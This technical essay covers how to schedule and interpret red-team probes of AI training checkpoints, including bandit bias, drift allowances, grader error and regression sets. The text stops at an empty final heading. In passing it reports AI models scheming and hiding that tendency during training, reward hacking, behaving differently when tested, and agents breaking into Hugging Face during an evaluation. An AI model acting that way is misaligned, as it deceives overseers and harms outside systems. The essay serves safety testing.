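The screen can be a different kind of test from the full one. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft template for developers whose models are behind the leading ones, begins with low-cost preliminary evaluations. AISI suggests testing when a model passes the previous best on general capability benchmarks, and again after significant changes to the system, such as new tools or a longer context window.

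Capability benchmarks are a sensible trigger for testing dangerous abilities, but they can miss other failures. In the coding model that Beigi and colleagues trained, reward hacking took hold only after success on the complete tests had peaked, so a trigger based on a new best score on those tests would not have fired while hacking was rising. The model's answers to questions about hacked programs changed before its behaviour did, so they would have made a better screen.

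### When developers and outside evaluators test

Developers have promised for several years to test models during training. OpenAI's original preparedness framework, as quoted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, called for evaluations at every doubling of effective compute, a measure of training effort that accounts for improvements in algorithms. On that schedule, up to half of a run's effective compute can be used between the last two tests. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company evaluates capabilities during development as well as before deployment.

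Anthropic tests several snapshots of each model but publishes mainly the results for the final one. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic states that results come from the final snapshot unless it specifies otherwise. Outsiders therefore see few of the earlier measurements that informed the decision.

The most important decision about a model can come before its release. Anthropic held its first 24-hour alignment review before an early version of Claude Mythos Preview went into widespread internal use, because it was concerned that the model might damage internal systems. Internal use began on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the system card appeared. A tester who had saved the whole budget for the final snapshot would have had no results for that review.

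Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes a broader case against relying on the final checkpoint. It concerns models that scheme consistently, not just in isolated lapses. Such a model would escape detection if it chose its moments well and evaluators could not understand its reasoning. A tendency to scheme might be visible for part of training but not later, either because the model has learned to conceal it or because training has suppressed its outward signs.

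Apollo says it is very uncertain about this, but thinks scheming is probably substantially easier to detect during training. It also acknowledges that nobody has yet seen such a schemer emerge in ordinary training, so evaluators don't know exactly what to test for. Apollo intends to run these assessments itself, so it has an interest in their adoption. The early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 shows that a checkpoint can behave much worse than the released model, although that behaviour was easy to see.

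If Apollo is right, an accurate estimate of the current failure rate is the wrong goal. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 10% of probes at checkpoints 8 to 10 and never again. At checkpoint 20, a discounted estimate with λ = 0.8 would be about 0.5%, and a window of nine checkpoints would give exactly zero. Both estimates are close to the true rate at checkpoint 20, but neither reveals the earlier spike, which Apollo would want to investigate. Testers looking for such spikes should record each category's highest measured rate as well as its latest. They also need to test many checkpoints, but can use only a few probes at each. With 25 probes per checkpoint, they would have a 93% chance of finding the behaviour at each of the three affected checkpoints.

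Apollo describes two ways for outside evaluators to test checkpoints: they can send the developer a fixed set of tests to run, or they can get direct access and choose new tests based on the results. Apollo considers direct access strictly more useful, and the adaptive rules in the bandit literature would need something like it. A fixed set can still support an even spread of tests or a simple screen, and Apollo argues that developers can start running fixed sets immediately. Apollo does not expect either kind of testing to delay releases, since both can run alongside training.

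The argument grew stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught this incident because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and controls as much as on the model. More probes of the model's weights, at any checkpoint, would not measure the monitoring or controls.

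In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptably low. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration for now. Bu Shuqing reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that the guidelines require a second team member to write a dissenting report and allow any senior leader reviewing the case to veto the run. Training pauses automatically if staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time. The developer must also have a plan to pause all affected runs if a new problem undermines the safety case.

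Under these rules, test results determine whether training continues, so a false alarm can do more harm. A loose trigger is acceptable when it leads to 300 extra probes, but not when it stops a frontier training run. A two-stage test works well here, with a loose screen for starting follow-up tests and a much stricter standard for pausing training.

The stage of development also affects which failures deserve the most weight. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes containing models in sandboxes during research, testing their alignment when staff begin to use them, and guarding against misuse when the public begins to use them. A tester following that sequence would give more weight to sandbox escape attempts at early checkpoints and save most probes of public misuse for checkpoints close to release.

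Outside evaluators are only beginning to get the access they need. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that these evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment. It recommends continuous assessment inside the companies, with detailed reports at least every quarter. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's agreement, under which six people will spend four months at OpenAI studying models through training, evaluation and internal use.

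Another of the four, METR, will be able to sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and set its own priorities within agreed limits, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

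Apollo's July proposal includes a narrower inspection for companies reluctant to share training data. The developer and the evaluator would pick two checkpoints that are close together in training but behave very differently, and the developer would share only the data used between them. Finding such a pair requires enough probes on both sides of the change, so the budget cannot all be spent on the final checkpoint.

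## How far a reported failure rate can be trusted

Testers report a failure rate for each category, usually with an interval. The rate can mislead because testers chose where to probe based on earlier results, the model has changed since the older probes, a rare failure hasn't appeared yet, or the grader makes mistakes.

### Probes that follow earlier results

UCB sends more probes to categories with high observed failure rates, which makes the observed rates too low on average. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves this for a broad class of rules that includes UCB, Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy. The main condition is that a higher average for one option never makes the rule less likely to choose it.

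Choosing where to probe based on earlier results can make observed failure rates too low on average, even with only three probes. Suppose categories X and Y both fail 20% of the time. The tester probes each once and gives the third probe to the one with the higher observed rate, or to X if they tie. If Y's first probe finds no failure, Y never gets another, and its observed rate stays at 0%. If Y's first probe finds a failure and X's does not, Y gets the third probe, which lowers its observed rate from 100% to 60% on average. Y can therefore get an extra probe when its observed rate starts too high, but never when it starts too low. Over many repetitions, the observed rate averages 13.6% for Y and 18.4% for X.

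Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a general formula for the average error:

−Cov(observed rate, number of probes) / expected number of probes

If testers send more probes where the observed rate is high, the covariance is positive, so the error is negative. If they fix the number of probes beforehand, as in an even split, the covariance is zero.

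The bias can be large with realistic sample sizes. Suppose testers run 20 probes of category A, whose true failure rate is 5%, and add 80 more only if they see a failure. About 36% of the time, they see none and record a rate of 0%. Across all repetitions of this test, the recorded rate averages 3.6%.

In simulations by Nie and colleagues, a UCB rule's estimate for the best option soon became accurate, but its estimates for the other options could stay too low for a long time. In red-teaming, the understated failure rates would therefore mostly be for categories where the model seldom fails. The proofs assume that failure rates never change and that each estimate averages all past results. A sliding window limits the underestimation because unusually low results eventually drop out of the average.

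Other choices push the reported rate up. A tester who probes a category until the first failure, then divides one by the number of probes, will report 15.8% on average for a true rate of 5%. Reporting only the worst category also inflates the rate. If four categories all fail 5% of the time and each gets 100 probes, the highest observed rate averages 7.3%. Shin and colleagues prove that one UCB rule for finding the best option overstates the average of the option it selects, even though its sampling pushes averages down.

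Nie and colleagues tested three corrections:

- *Held-out data.* The tester takes two samples at each step, using one to guide later choices and the other only for estimation. This removes the bias but halves the data, so the mean squared error was 1% to 35% higher than with no correction.
- *Conditional likelihood.* This method accounts for how probable each choice was, given the results so far. It removed 82% to 98% of the bias and also reduced the mean squared error. However, the tester must know the exact selection rule and add random noise to its choices.
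- *Propensity weighting.* The tester divides each result by the probability of having collected it. This removes the bias, but the mean squared error was 2.4 to 4 times as high.

Checkpoint testers can get held-out data more easily by reserving a fixed number of probes for every category at every checkpoint. The average of those probes alone is unbiased. When testers screen categories and then run follow-up tests, the average of the follow-up probes alone is also unbiased, but pooling them with the screening probes can bias the estimate. For a category with a 1% failure rate, when 25 screening probes produce two or more failures, pooling them with 300 follow-up probes gives an average estimate of 1.6%, compared with 1% from the follow-up probes alone.

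### Intervals that describe the past

The usual interval around a windowed or discounted average shows how far chance could have moved that average. It is an interval for the weighted average of past failure rates, so today's rate may lie outside it.

At checkpoint 20, a window of nine checkpoints holds 900 probes of category B under an even split, with 153 expected failures. Those counts give a 95% interval of 14.7% to 19.6%, which excludes B's current true rate of 21%. Intervals calculated this way would include the current rate only about 14% of the time. More probes per checkpoint would narrow the interval but leave it centered near 17%.

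To cover today's rate, testers have to add an allowance for drift. Mazzetto and Upfal bound the error of a window by its statistical error plus the largest difference between the current distribution and any earlier one in the window. If the failure rate moves by at most δ per checkpoint, the average can be off by no more than the lag under steady drift, δ(W−1)/2 for a window or δλ/(1−λ) for a discount. Testers can widen the interval by that amount on both sides. For category B at checkpoint 20, with δ equal to one percentage point, this gives:

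| Window | Interval for noise alone | Drift allowance | Interval for today's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.2%–30.0% | 0 points | 14.2%–30.0% |
| 3 | 15.9%–24.9% | 1 point | 14.9%–25.9% |
| 9 | 14.7%–19.6% | 4 points | 10.7%–23.6% |

The nine-checkpoint window has the narrowest interval before the correction, but the three-checkpoint window has the narrowest one after it.

The allowance is reliable only if the failure rate changes by no more than δ between checkpoints. In the exploratory training run described earlier, the unsafe rate moved by as much as 3.1 points between checkpoints. Setting δ to 3.1 points would make the allowance for nine checkpoints 12.4 points, and the older results would be of little use. A sudden jump can also exceed the assumed δ. When category C's failures return at checkpoint 15, the nine-checkpoint window gives an upper limit of 8.5%, even with a one-point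 δ, while the latest 100 probes alone give an interval of 13.3% to 28.9%. Because the two intervals do not overlap, testers can conclude that δ was too small and should discard the older results for this estimate.

### Looking more than once

A standard 95% interval is valid for one sample size fixed in advance, but testers who follow a series of checkpoints examine the results many times. If they pool all results for a category with a steady failure rate and recalculate the interval after each of 20 checkpoints, the chance that at least one interval misses the true rate is about 25%. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) notes that looking at the data to decide when to stop is a well-known form of p-hacking.

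A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary intervals, where the 95% guarantee applies to each sample size separately. Because a confidence sequence covers all sample sizes together, testers can check the results after each probe and stop whenever they like without invalidating the guarantee.

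Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a simple formula. For results that are either 0 or 1, the 95% version is

observed rate ± 0.85 × √((ln ln 2t + 3.84) / t)

after t probes. The margin is 20 percentage points after 100 probes, roughly twice the ordinary margin for a 50% failure rate. Like UCB1's padding, it is far too cautious for low failure rates. Howard and colleagues recommend it only where simplicity is vital. They also provide intervals that adapt to the observed variance, and one of their methods stays below twice the ordinary width over a wide range of sample sizes.

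The guarantee also holds when earlier results determine the number of probes. A category's average under UCB may be biased, but a confidence sequence for that category remains valid as long as its failure rate stays constant.

Confidence sequences do not correct for drift. When the rate changes, Howard and colleagues' intervals cover the running average of all the rates so far. Discounted intervals cover a weighted average, as *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) shows for one type of sequence. For category B, the running average at checkpoint 20 is 11.5%, about half the current rate. Testers can avoid this gap by starting a new sequence at each checkpoint. If they pool checkpoints, they also need the drift allowance.

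### When testers have seen no failures

If a category has a failure rate of p, the chance of seeing no failures in n probes is (1−p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1−p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1−p) = −3.0

For small p, ln(1−p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

For category D, 100 probes without a failure at one checkpoint give an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate. If the rate has stayed constant, a window of nine checkpoints lowers the limit to 0.33%, and the full series of 2,000 probes lowers it to 0.15%. At a rate of 0.15%, a million such requests from users would produce 1,500 failures. The limit also applies only to behaviour under test, which may differ from behaviour in use if the model recognises tests.

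The rule also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only one in five, the limit becomes 15/n. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, measured a recall of about 0.2 across failure patterns. It concludes that a reported rate of 0% cannot bound the true rate without independent human data, because the share of failures the grader misses is unknown.

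### Forecasting rare failures

A response that is not a failure may still have come close to being one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to forecast failures that never occurred in testing. Their method works in four steps:

1. For each query, estimate the probability p that the model's response would show the harmful behaviour.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out small probabilities.
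3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that reach each score.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

Suppose one query in 100 has a probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. The line through those two points predicts that one query in 10,000 will reach 0.2%, and one in 100,000 will reach 1.7%.

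Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate directly from the model's output probabilities. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts missed by much more. About a third of the forecasts were too low, whereas a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores forecast too low 72% of the time.

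A smaller test sampled 100 to 500 responses per query to predict whether the worst query would produce harmful instructions more than half the time. The predictions were correct in 75% of cases. All these tests drew the evaluation queries and the later queries from the same source, but a real attacker's queries would not come from that source.

Later tests have given mixed results on how reliable such forecasts are. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen for its large error, it was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, although the larger set had only about eight times as many prompts as the sample.

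*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) had more success with a related method. Its estimates from 30% of 7,725 queries reliably indicated the worst-case risk in the rest. However, the queries were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, split at random, so almost every request appeared in both the 30% sample and the remainder.

Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis helps explain the difference. A forecast will be too low if real use includes a dangerous kind of prompt that is too rare to appear in the sample. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a harmful request, a million test prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in use will contain about a hundred. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that forecasts about it become more accurate, but in checkpoint testing that would create a new checkpoint to test.

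A failure rate measured with only a few attempts per request is not enough to predict how often requests would succeed if testers made many more attempts. Suppose testers try each request once and succeed 1% of the time. If every request has a 1% chance of working on each attempt, 100 attempts at each would succeed at least once on about 63% of them. If one request in a hundred always works and the others never do, the figure would remain 1%. Testing more requests once each cannot distinguish these cases. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that the problem persists with any fixed number of attempts per request, so a forecast for many more attempts depends on an assumption about how success rates vary across requests.

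For category D, testers could run the same queries at every checkpoint and check whether the highest probabilities of a harmful response rise, long before a failure appears. Estimating these probabilities by repeated sampling would take too many probes, because 400 would cover only four queries at 100 responses each. Calculating the probability of a fixed harmful response takes a single pass through the model, but outside testers often cannot see the model's output probabilities.

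### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Let the *true-positive rate* be the share of real failures that the grader marks as failures, and the *false-positive rate* the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly marks as failures. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published for medical tests in 1978. In these terms it is

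true failure rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 3% of acceptable responses. For category A, the reported rate would be 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 7.35%, and the formula recovers the true rate of 5%, since (0.0735 − 0.03) / 0.87 = 0.05. Low failure rates are usually overestimated, because most responses are acceptable and the grader flags some of them by mistake. For category D, the reported rate would be 3.1%, about 30 times the true rate.

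Testers have to estimate the grader's error rates from responses that people have also labelled, which adds uncertainty. With 100 labelled failures, 100 labelled acceptable responses and 2,000 probes, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives the corrected rate for A a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points for a perfect grader. More probes would hardly help because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate. People should therefore spend most of their time labelling acceptable responses.

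For rare failures, the correction is too imprecise to be useful. Having people check every flagged response works better. In 2,000 probes of D, the grader would flag about 62 responses, of which only about two would be real failures. This check shows how many flagged failures are real, as the audit in Mitra's Gemma study did, but not how many the grader missed.

False positives can also make a bandit rule sample the wrong category. If a grader wrongly flags 15% of the acceptable responses in a category that truly fails 1% of the time, the observed failure rate is about 16%. UCB would then sample that category more often than A, and most of the failures it recorded would be grading errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) identifies a similar problem with attacks that generate many candidates, which can accumulate false positives and seem more successful than they are.

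### When the grader changes

Like a change in the criterion for failure, a new grader can make it look as if the model has changed. Suppose testers switch to one that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags only 1% of acceptable responses. At checkpoint 20, the two graders would report:

| Category | True rate | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| B | 21% | 21.3% | 17.6% |
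| C | 20% | 20.4% | 16.8% |
| D | 0.1% | 3.1% | 1.1% |

Every category seems to improve, although the model is the same.

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) measured how the choice of grader changes a reported rate by grading the same stored responses with two OpenAI models. Attack success against Gemini 2.0 Flash in two conditions was 79% and 32% when GPT-5 nano graded, but 68% and 21% when GPT-5 mini did. If a tester switched graders after nine checkpoints of 100 probes each, a fall from 32% to 21% would trigger the likelihood-ratio detector for known checkpoint boundaries at the fourth checkpoint after the switch. Comparisons made with a single grader were much safer, since the two conditions differed by 47 percentage points under both graders.

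A newer grader is not necessarily stricter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how successive versions of three open-weight models scored the same machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen version was more lenient. The new Gemma version was stricter on specially chosen examples, but on ordinary proposals the difference was too small to be sure of. The new Mistral version gave 93% of proposals the same score, even though it wrote specific comments on each. It could still tell good from bad in code reviews, so a grader that works for one kind of material may fail on another.

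Zhang and Yang suggest running about 200 trial gradings before adopting a new version of the grader. If only the average score has shifted, testers can recalibrate. If the items now rank differently, they need to regrade the old material. If nearly everything gets the same score, they should not use the new version. In checkpoint testing, the simplest protection is to store every response and regrade the whole series whenever the grader changes.

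Even an unchanged grader may make different mistakes on different checkpoints. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example in which two systems have the same true attack success rate, but their expected measured rates are 46% and 60% because the grader errs differently on each. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that one grader's true-positive rate on biology exam questions exceeded its false-positive rate by 38 percentage points for one model's answers, but by only 9 points for another's. Applying one model's correction to both could reverse which model appeared better.

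Suppose later checkpoints discuss dangerous topics at greater length while still refusing to help, and the grader's false-positive rate rises from 3% to 6%. The observed rate for category A would rise to 10.2%, and a correction that still assumed 3% false positives would give 8.3%, although the true rate is still 5%. Testers therefore need some human labels from later checkpoints, especially when a measured rate changes for unknown reasons.

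## When forgetting old failures is dangerous

Discounts, windows and restarts give old failures less weight to keep them from distorting the estimate of the current failure rate. But testers also use old failures to decide what to look for, since a model may repeat them. Giving old failures less weight can therefore make the search worse even when it improves the estimate.

### A fixed failure that returns

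By checkpoint 14 of the running example, a nine-checkpoint window contains nothing from before the fix, and category C looks as if it had always failed about 1% of the time. Suppose testers therefore cut C to m probes per checkpoint. When its failure rate returns to 20% at checkpoint 15, the chance that none of the m probes finds a failure is 0.8ᵐ, which is 33% for 5 probes, 11% for 10 and about 4% for 14.

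A single failure would not settle the question, because 14 probes of a category with a 1% rate also produce at least one failure 13% of the time. Old results help testers interpret what they see. If they remember that C used to fail 20% of the time, they can compare two definite possibilities: the rate is still 1%, or it has gone back to 20%. Two failures in ten probes favour a return by

(0.20/0.01)² × (0.80/0.99)⁸ ≈ 73 to 1

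If the testers had put the chance of a return at this checkpoint at 5%, they should now put it at 79%. The likelihood-ratio detector would not raise an alarm on the same ten probes. It has to allow for changes of any size at any time, so it needs more evidence than testers who know which rate to watch for.

Later training can plausibly bring a fixed failure back. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, review research showing that fine-tuning on harmless medical, legal or coding data can weaken a model's refusals. They also warn that unlearning methods may only suppress dangerous behaviour, since other researchers have recovered such behaviour with light fine-tuning. In the reward-hacking experiments, hacking came back much faster than it had first developed.

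Software engineers have a similar problem with the tests they run after every change to a program. Marijan (2022) explains in *Comparative Study of Machine Learning Test Case Prioritization for Continuous Integration Testing* that a long test history includes failures that programmers have since fixed, while a short one can omit failures that still matter. Tests can also flip from failing to passing and back. The usual approach is to start with the tests that failed most recently, then run those that failed longer ago if time allows.

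### A severe failure seen once

The model fails on 0.1% of probes in category D. Suppose testers run 100 of these probes per checkpoint and find one failure, at checkpoint 3. With a window of three checkpoints, the estimated failure rate is 0.33% from checkpoint 3 through checkpoint 5, then drops to zero at checkpoint 6, even though the model has not changed. The estimate may stay at zero for a long time, because 500 probes have a 61% chance of finding no failures. With discounting at λ = 0.8, the estimate never reaches zero, but by checkpoint 13 it is 0.02%, which rounds to 0.0% at one decimal place.

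A correctly calculated upper limit does not fall in the same way. By the rule of three, 500 probes without a failure give an upper limit of 0.6%, while one failure in the full 2,000 probes gives a limit of 0.24%. Forgetting the failure is harmful because it makes the estimate reassuring and loses the transcript, which can prove that the model is capable of the behaviour and help developers find out what went wrong.

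A global restart can also erase such a failure. If C's return triggered a restart at checkpoint 15, testers would lose D's first 1,400 probes, which have a 75% chance of including at least one failure. D's 600 probes from then until checkpoint 20 have only a 45% chance of including one.

Testers can also miss that a category needs a retest. Suppose they stop probing C after checkpoint 14, when its discounted rate is 2.8%. With no new results, the rate stays at 2.8% through checkpoint 20, even though C fails 20% of the time from checkpoint 15. The discounted number of probes falls from 478 to 125, which nearly doubles the padding, so a UCB rule would eventually send probes back to C. Testers can't see this change on a dashboard that displays only the rate. Adding the date of the last probe and the effective sample size would take almost no work.

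### Why regret hides these losses

Regret counts every missed failure equally, whatever its severity, so missing one in D adds no more regret than missing one in A. Since D rarely fails, a rule that never probes it misses only about two failures per 2,000 probes.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes a more general problem. Most guarantees in online learning are that the average regret per step tends to zero. A learner can meet that standard while making any number of mistakes, however harmful, as long as they become rare enough relative to the number of steps. Relying on the standard therefore means assuming that no mistake is catastrophic.

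In their own model, each step has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner tries to maximise the product of these probabilities instead of a sum of payoffs. Suppose the risk per step is 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. As T grows from 100 to 10,000, the risk per step falls from 10% to 1%, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout also falls, from about one in 38,000 to practically zero.

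Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, a learner must either keep asking a mentor for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, the learner's added risk and its rate of asking can both shrink to zero. The comparison with red-teaming applies to releases, where a failure that testers missed can reach users. A failure found in testing is useful, not catastrophic.

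Developers can also keep severe failures out of the sum. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes assigning a monetary cost to failures where that is possible, such as a mistaken refund, and setting hard limits on the others, such as a severe clinical error. Good results elsewhere cannot compensate for exceeding a hard limit. Testers following this approach would first reserve the probes they need for D and let UCB allocate the rest. Checking a 0.5% limit for D requires results from several checkpoints, which an estimator with a short memory would discard.

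### Rerunning old failures

A *regression set* is a permanent collection of tests for past failures, which testers rerun on every new checkpoint. Li and colleagues recommend using their 40 workplace scenarios this way, because a newer model is not always safer than the one it replaces.

Testers could use fewer probes if they could predict which old failures would return. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined the related problem of predicting which questions a model will start to get wrong after an update. Across six model updates and six benchmarks, no single signal worked everywhere. The new model's confidence was the best guide for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the old and new models' output probabilities worked better for harder mathematics and code. The study measured accuracy, not safety,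 but it suggests that testers cannot yet replace reruns with a general-purpose predictor.

How much a rerun adds depends on how a category's failures are spread across its prompts. C's 20% rate could mean that every prompt fails one time in five, or that one prompt in five always fails. In the first case, rerunning five old failures is no better than running five new probes, and will miss C's return 33% of the time. In the second case, a single rerun will reveal C's return if the same prompts fail again. Testers can tell which case applies by repeating a few failed prompts several times when they first find them.

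The red team should keep regression results out of the estimated failure rate, because it chose those prompts for having failed before. If C's true failure rate is 20%, its regression tests could fail anywhere from 20% to 100% of the time.

Regression sets also use more of the probe budget as they grow. If testers in the running example split their probes evenly and keep every prompt that fails, they will have about 146 tests after checkpoint 5 and 299 after checkpoint 14. Rerunning all of them at checkpoint 15 would use three quarters of that checkpoint's 400 probes. Google has this problem on a much larger scale and, according to *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing*, cannot run regression tests on each code change individually, even with enormous resources. In the running example, a limit of ten tests per category would use 10% of the budget, but testers would have to choose which failures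 to keep.

In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) suggest that companies building on other developers' models group the tests in their regression sets by type of risk, set a threshold for each group, and hold back an update if any group misses its threshold. In a small manual trial with 25 prompts and seven Claude models, code for databases and authentication was fairly stable, but tasks that required a strict data format got worse in several versions, which an overall score could have hidden.

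Chishti and colleagues give zero security violations as an example threshold, but a prompt that sometimes fails can meet it by chance. The trial ran each prompt three to five times, and a prompt that fails 20% of the time passes three runs in a row 51% of the time. They acknowledge that they set their thresholds by intuition and do not know how many runs are enough. They also report a database function that passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suspect the provider made an unannounced change. Chance could also explain the failure, since identical prompts sometimes passed and sometimes failed in their other tests.

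### Minimum probes and rotating retests

A regression set covers only failures that testers have already found. To catch new ones, testers can give every category a minimum number of fresh probes at each checkpoint. A minimum of 14 per category would take 56 of the 400 probes. At checkpoint 1, a tester with perfect knowledge would expect to find about 7 fewer failures with this minimum than the 80 expected without it. The minimum would not change SW-UCB's allocation, because its wide padding already gives every category more than 14 probes. It would have more effect on rules that concentrate their probes, and it becomes impractical as the number of categories grows, since 28 categories would require 392 of the 400 probes.

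If the list of categories is long, testers can retest them in rotation. One rule from software testing is to run a test if it has failed recently, is new, or has not run for a set time. Because of the time limit, even tests that have never failed are run again.

In the running example, testers could reserve 100 probes at each checkpoint to test one category thoroughly, taking A, B, C and D in turn. C's turn would come at checkpoints 3, 7, 11, 15 and 19, so they would see its return immediately. If C's turn came one checkpoint earlier in each cycle, they might not see its return until checkpoint 18. However, using 100 probes at once gives testers more room for a fresh search for attacks than using 25 at each of four checkpoints. Some events also justify testing every category at once. Mitra recommends a comprehensive safety evaluation after any change of architecture, such as adding image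 input.

### Keeping a record of the worst results

A permanent note of each category's highest measured failure rate takes almost no storage and keeps evidence of problems that came and went. Santos de Moura and colleagues tracked the gap between how often models wrote working code and how often they wrote secure code. Comparing only the first and newest versions would show the gap narrowing for Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, but miss that it widened in between. The widening appeared with 50 attempts per task but not with one, so the note should include how testers measured the rate.

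Picking the highest of many measurements inflates the estimated failure rate, just as picking the worst category does. For category A, with 100 probes at each of 20 checkpoints, the highest observed rate will average 9.4%. Testers should therefore store the number of probes with the rate and repeat an alarming measurement before relying on it.

Testers also need a fixed baseline to notice slow drift. In the process that Zhang and colleagues describe, each accepted version can become the reference for evaluating the next, so category B could get 19 points worse in one-point steps.

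### Remembering failures longer than successes

Network engineers have studied devices that alternate between good and bad behaviour. In *A trust evaluation framework in distributed networks*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2006) analysed attacks on systems that rate how far devices can trust one another. *Trust management for defending on-off attacks* (2015) explains that such systems need to let devices regain trust after honest errors, but attackers can exploit this by disguising deliberate misbehaviour as temporary errors.

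*An Efficient Recommendation Filtering-based Trust Model for Securing Internet of Things* (2025) points out that when recent behaviour gets more weight, a malicious service can earn a high rating with a few good transactions, and a reliable one can look malicious after a few technical faults.

Testers could respond by forgetting failures more slowly than successes. Suppose they multiply the total of failures by 0.95 at each checkpoint and the total of non-failures by 0.8, then divide the failures by the sum of the two. With 100 probes per category at each checkpoint and exactly the expected number of failures, C and A would have these estimates:

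| Checkpoint | C: true rate | C: 0.8 for all results | C: 0.95 for failures | A: true rate | A: 0.95 for failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1% | 14.8% | 21.7% | 5% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 1% | 5.7% | 15.0% | 5% | 8.6% |
| 14 | 1% | 2.8% | 12.2% | 5% | 10.1% |
| 15 | 20% | 6.4% | 15.2% | 5% | 10.5% |
| 20 | 20% | 15.6% | 26.9% | 5% | 12.0% |

Suppose the testers run extra tests on any category whose estimated failure rate exceeds 10%. With the ordinary discount, C's estimate drops below 10% at checkpoint 8. Its failures return at checkpoint 15, but the estimate does not exceed 10% again until checkpoint 17. With the slower discount for failures, the estimate stays above 10% throughout, so the testers are still running extra tests on C when its failures return.

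The drawback is that this method raises false alarms for C at all nine checkpoints of its quiet period and for A from checkpoint 14 on, although A's rate never changes. In a long series with a constant rate, the method multiplies the estimated odds of failure by (1 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.95) = 4. A's estimate would eventually reach 17.4%, more than three times its true rate. With a discount factor of 0.9 for failures, the odds would only double and A's estimate would settle at 9.5%, but C's estimate at checkpoint 14 would be only 7.5%, below the limit. The result is better used as a score for deciding what to retest than as an estimate of the failure rate.

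### Separate memories for choosing probes and judging safety

Testers can avoid much of this conflict by keeping two records. They can choose the next probe using a discounted or windowed record, which adapts quickly, and judge safety using a permanent record of every result with its checkpoint, prompt, response and grader. Old results then carry less weight in choosing probes but remain available for judging safety.

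At checkpoint 14, the short record shows a failure rate of about 1% for C. The permanent record includes the 900 probes since the fix, with an interval of 0.5% to 1.9%. It also includes the earlier rate of 20% and the prompts that produced it. Testers can use that history to set a higher minimum for C than for a category that has never been a problem, for example 14 probes per checkpoint instead of 5.

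Storage takes few resources compared with probes, but regrading old responses when the grader changes takes work. A developer with two records can also quote whichever gives the better result, so it should decide before testing which figures will determine a release.

### What old tests cannot show

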